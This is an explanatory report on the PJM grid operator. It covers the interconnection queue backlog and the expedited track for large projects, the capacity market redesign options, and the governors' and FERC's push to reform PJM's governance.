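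Many developers applied before they had financing or permits, because waiting meant a later place in the queue. PJM closed the queue in 2022 to clear the backlog and switch to studying projects in groups, called cycles. The closure also kept out projects that were ready to build.

The first cycle under the new process contains 715 projects with a combined rated output of 201.5 GW. That exceeds PJM's record summer demand of 165 GW, set in 2006, but developers will not build all of it. SmartestEnergy's *PJM's Capacity Backstop Plan Reflects a New Reality for Power Markets* warns against judging supply by the size of the queue, since projects still need financing, permits and a grid connection. If developers completed one project in ten, they would add about 20 GW of rated output, and PJM would credit those projects with less capacity than that.

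Mills had told governors that new applicants could expect an agreement in one to two years, so PJM would have to work between two and five times as fast to meet the signers' 150-day limit. PJM did not adopt the limit for ordinary projects.

### The fast track

The PJM board instead chose an Expedited Interconnection Track, which PJM would run alongside the regular cycles. In its January letter, the board promised developers a connection agreement within ten months of applying, twice the time the signers wanted. Plants would have to start operating within three years of the application.

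To qualify, a project must supply at least 250 MW of credited capacity, and the state must commit to speeding up its permits. PJM would accept ten projects a year, in the order they applied. The American Public Power Association reported in February that PJM planned to end the program after 2027. Twenty projects of the minimum size would add 5,000 MW of capacity, less than the shortfall in the July auction, though larger plants could add considerably more.

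PJM planned to save time partly by making developers take more risk. Developers would have to control the whole site when they applied and could not change the plant's size, fuel or equipment before signing a connection agreement. They would also have to pay for all the grid upgrades their project needed, based on rough cost estimates, without sharing the cost with other developers.

Each application would require a nonrefundable $500,000 study deposit and a second deposit based on the plant's size. For a 500 MW plant, the second deposit would be $5 million if the developer had a contract with a data center or other large load, and $10 million if it did not. The lower deposit would encourage data centers to bring their own supply.

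### Does the fast track favor gas?

Critics say the size requirement keeps out clean energy. The fact sheet *PJM Reforms in Progress* describes the track as "essentially restricting participation from battery storage and renewable energy resources". PJM responds that every fuel type can apply, including storage.

PJM is correct about the formal rule, but the minimum applies to credited capacity rather than rated output. A gas turbine with a 79 percent credit needs a rated output of about 316 MW to qualify. A battery with a 50 percent credit would need 500 MW, which a developer could build. A solar farm with a 10 percent credit would need 2,500 MW, and few solar farms would approach that size.

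The three-year deadline, by contrast, favors batteries over large gas plants, which take longer to build. A gas developer without a turbine on order would probably miss it. Overall, the track therefore favors gas projects that already have equipment, could admit some very large batteries, and almost excludes solar.

PJM has a reason to prefer large projects if its engineers can study only ten a year. But several medium-sized batteries in good locations might add capacity sooner than one large gas plant. PJM could have let developers combine smaller projects, or set a lower minimum size for projects that could open within two years.

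Supporters of renewables also point to construction elsewhere. IEEFA's *PJM lags badly in renewable, battery buildout, consumers pay the price* cites a federal estimate that wind and solar will provide 93.7 percent of the increase in US electricity generation through 2027. This shows that developers can build wind and solar quickly, but not that the two could replace the same amount of gas capacity, because the estimate measures energy over a whole year and PJM's shortage concerns the hours when supply is tightest.

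### What faster studies can and cannot fix

PJM controls only part of the time it takes to open a power plant. On the fast track, its study would take up to ten of the 36 months between application and operation. If PJM met the signers' 150-day limit, the study would end about five months sooner. That could let a battery open before the next summer, but it would do little for a gas developer waiting several years for turbines.

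Even after PJM approves a connection, a transmission owner may need to build new equipment before the plant can deliver its full output. PJM would let fast-track plants start with limited output while that work continued. The developer also needs local and state permits, and a lender who believes the plant will earn enough to repay its debt. The governors have more influence over permits than PJM does, so the fast track requires their states to help.

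PJM's board noted in January that many projects with signed connection agreements were not moving quickly to construction, despite very high capacity prices. Faster studies would not help those projects, which had already been studied.

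## The request for market reform and the governors' claim to a say in PJM

The signers wanted PJM to reform its capacity market in time for the May 2027 auction and "return to market fundamentals". PJM described three possible designs in May 2026 but recommended none, and its own timetable makes a full redesign in time for the auction very unlikely. Many of the governors also wanted a formal role in running PJM, but the Statement doesn't include this request. FERC's chair gave PJM until the end of September 2026 to agree on changes to its governance, but PJM's members approved a plan that the states rejected.

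### A market with a cap and 15-year guarantees

Both the cap and the backstop procurement replace market decisions with administrative ones. The signers reconciled this with their call for market fundamentals by making the controls temporary. The cap ends with the 2029/2030 delivery year, so the May 2027 auction, for 2030/2031, would be the first without it. PJM similarly calls the backstop a "one-time, transitional procurement" in a passage that the State of New Jersey quoted in August. But the price guarantees run until May 2043, so for 13 years the reformed market would include plants whose income doesn't depend on its prices.

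If PJM has no new design by May 2027, it will have to let the price rise toward the regular maximum, ask FERC to extend the cap again, or postpone the auction.

### PJM's three options

On 6 May, PJM published a 70-page paper on market design. In it, Mills wrote that PJM had "deliberately refrained from recommending a path", according to E&E News' *In pivotal move, PJM puts new power market designs on the table*.

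In *Powering Reliability Through Market Design*, PJM's chief economist, Graf (2026), summarized the argument for members. The capacity market's designers had assumed that long-term contracts would protect most customers from price spikes, but suppliers never consistently signed them. High prices therefore reach customers quickly, and politicians intervene. Investors come to expect intervention and trust high prices less, so they build less and the shortage continues, a cycle Graf called a "credibility trap".

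He did not think the market had always been a failure. Over nearly 20 years, the region had replaced more than 50 GW of aging plants, and private investors had paid for over 40 GW of new ones. But a data center can now connect in two to three years, while a new power plant takes four to six years or more. The cost of building an efficient combined-cycle gas plant has roughly doubled.

| Option | How it would work | Main difficulty | PJM's timeline |
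|---|---|---|---|
| A: long-term contracts | LSEs, or PJM on their behalf, buy capacity for most demand years ahead and rely less on the base auction | Customers take on more of the risk of paying for plants they turn out not to need | 2 to 4 years |
| B: different levels of reliability | In a shortage, some customers or areas lose power before others | FERC, state regulators and legislatures would have to coordinate | Some rules soon, others over several years |
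| C: more revenue from energy | Energy prices rise further in emergencies, so plants need less capacity revenue | PJM would first have to change its energy market substantially | About a decade |

Suppose an LSE needs 1,000 MW and has long-term contracts for 900 MW at $300 per MW-day. If the auction price rises from $325 to $555, the LSE's average cost rises by about 8 percent, from $302.50 to $325.50. Without contracts, its cost would rise by 71 percent. Developers would still see the $555 price, but politicians would have less reason to cap it. If the auction price instead fell to $100, the LSE would still pay $280 on average, and its customers would miss most of the savings.

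Option C comes closest to a return to market fundamentals, because plants would earn more when customers most need their power. Option A would make long-term commitments, which the signers had requested as an emergency measure, a normal part of the market. PJM had presented "connect and manage" as the first step toward Option B, but FERC rejected the mandatory version in October.

### Responses and the missed deadline

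New Jersey's utility regulator agreed with PJM that one-year prices no longer attract enough new supply. It saw benefits in long-term contracts, particularly for clean energy, but warned that they would shift investment risk from developers to customers. It wanted data centers to bear that risk. It also doubted that Option C could help soon enough.

According to the same report, the market monitor objects to Option C because moving revenue from capacity to energy doesn't change the cost of connecting data centers without new generation. Customers could pay just as much through a different charge. The monitor would rather require data centers to supply their own power.

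Some smaller reforms could go ahead under any of the options. PJM could hold separate auctions for summer and winter, since the risk of winter shortages is growing and many plants perform differently by season. Analysis Group, a consultancy PJM hired to study the idea, found that the benefits would far outweigh the cost. Some proponents of reform want PJM to hold each auction a year or less before delivery, when it can forecast demand more accurately. That would reverse PJM's plan to return to a three-year lead time in May 2027 and give developers less notice.

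PJM held workshops over the summer. In July, consultants and staff for Pennsylvania's consumer advocate still called their views preliminary in *Revisiting Root Causes and Their Implications* (Felder and El Atieh, 2026). Utility Dive reported that PJM planned to continue the discussions through 2026. PJM estimated that a new system would take two to four years, so even if the region had chosen long-term contracts as soon as the paper came out, the system would have been in place no earlier than mid-2028, a year after the signers' deadline.

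### The governors' two board seats

In July 2025, after two long-serving board members had lost their seats, nine governors asked to propose candidates for the vacancies and for the states to keep that role permanently for both seats. Their *Open Letter to the PJM Board of Managers* (2025) describes a "crisis of confidence" and warns that talk of leaving PJM was becoming more common.

Glenn Davis, director of Virginia's energy department, explained the proposal to PJM's members a week later. The states would search for candidates and send a bipartisan list to PJM's Nominating Committee, which would check for conflicts of interest and forward its preferred names. Members would still vote on the candidates, and the process for the other seven seats would stay the same. The committee had refused to meet the governors, according to Davis's statement on behalf of the Governors of several PJM states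 (2025).

The request was modest, since the governors' candidates would still have needed the members' approval to join the board. But PJM did not reserve the seats for them. In September 2025, its members elected Robert Ethier and Le Xie to three-year terms (Calpine Solutions, *September 2025 Regulatory Bulletin*, 2025). In May 2026, they filled three more seats, again from candidates chosen by the existing committee (PJM, 2026).

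None of the Statement's seven headings concerns PJM's governance. The governors won White House support on prices and new plants, but the White House did not commit to helping them gain power over PJM. The omission probably made agreement easier, because the administration could support specific changes at PJM without giving Democratic governors lasting influence there.

### Why the states want filing rights

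The governors also wanted states to be able to bring PJM proposals to FERC, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *11 State Governors Put Pressure on the PJM* (2025). States can already ask for changes under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act, but proposals under Section 205 are much easier to get approved. FERC must generally accept a reasonable Section 205 proposal even if the commissioners would prefer something else, as Altenburg (2026) explains in *A "Grave Legitimacy Crisis" at PJM*.

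PJM itself lacks this right for some of its most important rules. Its Operating Agreement covers the energy market and transmission planning, and PJM can propose changes to it under Section 205 only with the members' approval. Each of the five sectors contributes a score between 0 and 1, and a proposal needs a total above 3.335. Two sectors can therefore block a proposal by voting unanimously against it, even if every member of the other three supports it.

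In 2024, PJM tried to move its transmission planning rules into the tariff, where it could change them without a member vote. The members refused, and FERC rejected PJM's attempt to do it through Section 206. *Pre-Conference Comments of the Organization of PJM States, Inc* (2026) uses the case to argue for a more independent board. The organization, which represents the states' utility regulators, also points out that none of PJM's more than 1,000 voting members has a duty to promote the public interest.

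When FERC approved the arrangement in 1997, it wanted to prevent transmission owners from controlling the rules, and it found that the Members Committee fairly represented the grid's users. The high voting threshold also stops a narrow majority of companies from changing the rules to suit themselves.

OPSI wants PJM to file any proposal that state regulators agree on for securing enough supply in the region. PJM could file its own alternative, and FERC would decide. The Southwest Power Pool already has a similar arrangement with its states. Leonard Tao, one of its directors, told the governors' 2025 conference that the pool "very rarely" had to file on the states' behalf, but that the possibility changed how states took part in negotiations.

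The regulators also support giving the PJM Governors' Collaborative a formal role. It could bring problems directly to PJM's board, recommend solutions when members disagree, and appoint three people to the Nominating Committee. The committee's chair does not vote, so if the existing members stayed, the governors' appointees would have three of ten votes, enough to influence the list of candidates but not to control it.

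### FERC's ultimatum

FERC held a conference on PJM's governance on 23 July 2026. Participants complained that members could in effect fire the board and that PJM's consultations often ended without results, Utility Dive reported. A more independent board and more state influence seemed to have broad support, according to *FERC will impose reforms if PJM fails to adopt changes by September* (Howland, 2026).

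Swett said PJM faced a "grave legitimacy crisis". She warned that FERC would "use the full extent of our legal authority" to impose credible reforms if the parties did not at least agree on them in principle by the end of September. On 10 August, FERC started mediation and ordered PJM to prepare proposals.

PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Outlines Governance Reforms* (2026) lists the main ones:

- PJM could propose changes to its energy market and transmission planning rules under Section 205, and most member votes would become advisory.
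- Board members would serve nine years instead of three. With nine voting seats, members would fill an average of one a year instead of three, so they would have less power to punish the board for an unpopular decision.
- State regulators could have some proposals on adequate supply filed at FERC, subject to conditions that included a member vote and a safeguard for reliability.
- The states would appoint representatives to the Nominating Committee.

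PJM was offering the states much of what they wanted, along with more power for itself. It did not offer reserved board seats.

The members voted on 30 September, the day of Swett's deadline. They considered plans from PJM, the consumer advocates and a group of members, and approved only the members' plan. Power Play NJ, a critic of the members, acknowledged in *Corporate PJM members shoot down consumer advocate proposal to reform grid operator* (2026) that this plan gave states somewhat more of a voice. But members could block the states' proposals before they reached FERC. OPSI and the Governors' Collaborative told PJM's board that the plan would expand the members' power by giving them new filing rights and control of a steering committee.

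The vote formally met Swett's deadline, but PJM told FERC the same day that the states were not satisfied with the plan. By 2 November, FERC had not carried out her threat, and Consumers for Better Grid's *Federal Energy Regulators Must Stand by Promises to Reform PJM* (2026) urged FERC to reject the members' plan and require a formal role for states.

#### What FERC can impose

Legal experts disagree about how much authority FERC has to change PJM's governance. Kelliher, a former FERC chair, urged FERC in *States cannot be granted filing rights under Section 205* (2026) to reject a proposal for states to share filing rights with PJM and its transmission owners. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School argues in *FERC has options for modernizing PJM's governance* (2026) that FERC's authority over transmission governance allows it to change who holds filing rights and who sits on the Nominating Committee.

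In 2002, a federal appeals court ruled that FERC could not force PJM's transmission owners to give up their right to propose their own rates, though the owners could give up some of it voluntarily. OPSI says its plan respects that ruling because PJM and the transmission owners would keep their rights and agree to file proposals for the states as well.

This makes the plan easier to defend if PJM and the transmission owners accept it, but less useful if FERC has to impose it. FERC's safest option is probably to change how members elect the board and vote on PJM's rules. FERC would still have to justify those changes under Section 206, and members could challenge them in court.

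### Could Pennsylvania leave PJM?

Shapiro said in September 2025 that if PJM did not move fast enough, Pennsylvania and its partner states were "prepared to chart a new course", according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office. Calpine Solutions reported that all 13 governors had threatened to leave, but most had asked for more influence without making that threat.

Pennsylvania cannot resign from PJM, because PJM's members are companies. The state would have to persuade or order its utilities to withdraw their transmission lines from PJM's control. Utilities could challenge such an order, and some of their parent companies also own lines in other PJM states. FERC would have to approve the transmission rates and rules that replaced PJM's. Duquesne Light applied to leave PJM in 2007, partly because of capacity costs, but agreed in 2008 to stay.

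The power lines could stay in place, but another operator would have to balance supply and demand, plan new lines, and meter and manage the flow of power across the new border with PJM. Pennsylvania could join a neighboring operator or create its own, which would need a control center and trained staff. Either choice would probably take years.

The cost of leaving PJM would depend on the terms. Under the October backstop plan, LSEs that left would still owe their share of the charges until the guarantees ended. PJM has already bought capacity through May 2029, and a new operator might have to honor some of those commitments. Pennsylvania would also lose some of the savings from sharing reserves with areas where demand peaks at different times. It sends large amounts of power to other states, so new barriers to trade could hurt both its plant owners and its neighbors' customers.

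Leaving the capacity market while staying in PJM would be less disruptive. Utilities can already supply their own capacity outside the base auction, but this is difficult in states such as Pennsylvania and New Jersey, where most utilities no longer own power plants. New Jersey once tried to secure its own capacity through contracts with new plants, but a federal court decision ended the program.

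By December 2026, no state had taken its utilities out of PJM. The threat to leave may have helped the governors get PJM's attention, but leaving would not give Pennsylvania more turbines or faster permits. In the fall, state officials were still pressing for more influence within PJM.

### Political pressure and responsibility for bills

Mills, PJM's board chair and interim president when the governors signed, called the joint intervention unprecedented. States had tried to influence PJM's market before, but the White House and all 13 governors had never jointly made a single set of requests.

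Critics fear that investors will stop trusting a market whose rules change whenever prices become politically painful. A finding by New Jersey's regulator partly supports this view, even though the state's governor signed the Statement. The regulator found that possible changes to the capacity market and uncertainty about data center demand were making developers less willing to build. A developer deciding on a plant in 2026 did not know whether the cap would end, what kind of market would replace the current one, or who would control PJM's board.

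Elected officials reply that they are accountable for electricity bills they have little power to control. New Jersey's regulator also defends intervention when supply cannot respond quickly to high prices. It cites a Natural Resources Defense Council estimate that only 7 percent of a projected $163 billion in capacity payments through 2033 would support new supply. Customers would pay the other $152 billion or so to existing plants, which governors could hardly be expected to accept just to reassure investors.

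PJM partly agrees with the governors. Mills wrote in May that important decisions about the value of reliability "belong to the people and institutions with democratic accountability for their consequences". Governors could decide how much reliability customers should pay for without setting auction prices, while PJM remained responsible for running the auctions and the grid.

Sudden changes probably damage investment more than state involvement itself does. A formal process, with published proposals and a ruling by FERC, would give investors more warning than an agreement drawn up with the White House in a week. The Southwest Power Pool's experience is encouraging, but its states all have utilities that own power plants and recover the cost through regulated rates. Many PJM states depend on private developers, who have to trust that the rules will last.

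States would also have to agree with one another. West Virginia wants to keep its coal plants running, while Illinois and New Jersey want more clean energy. OPSI therefore wants the Governors' Collaborative to adopt binding rules requiring broad regional support for any action. Such rules would limit sudden political intervention, but they could also give PJM another group that struggles to reach a decision.
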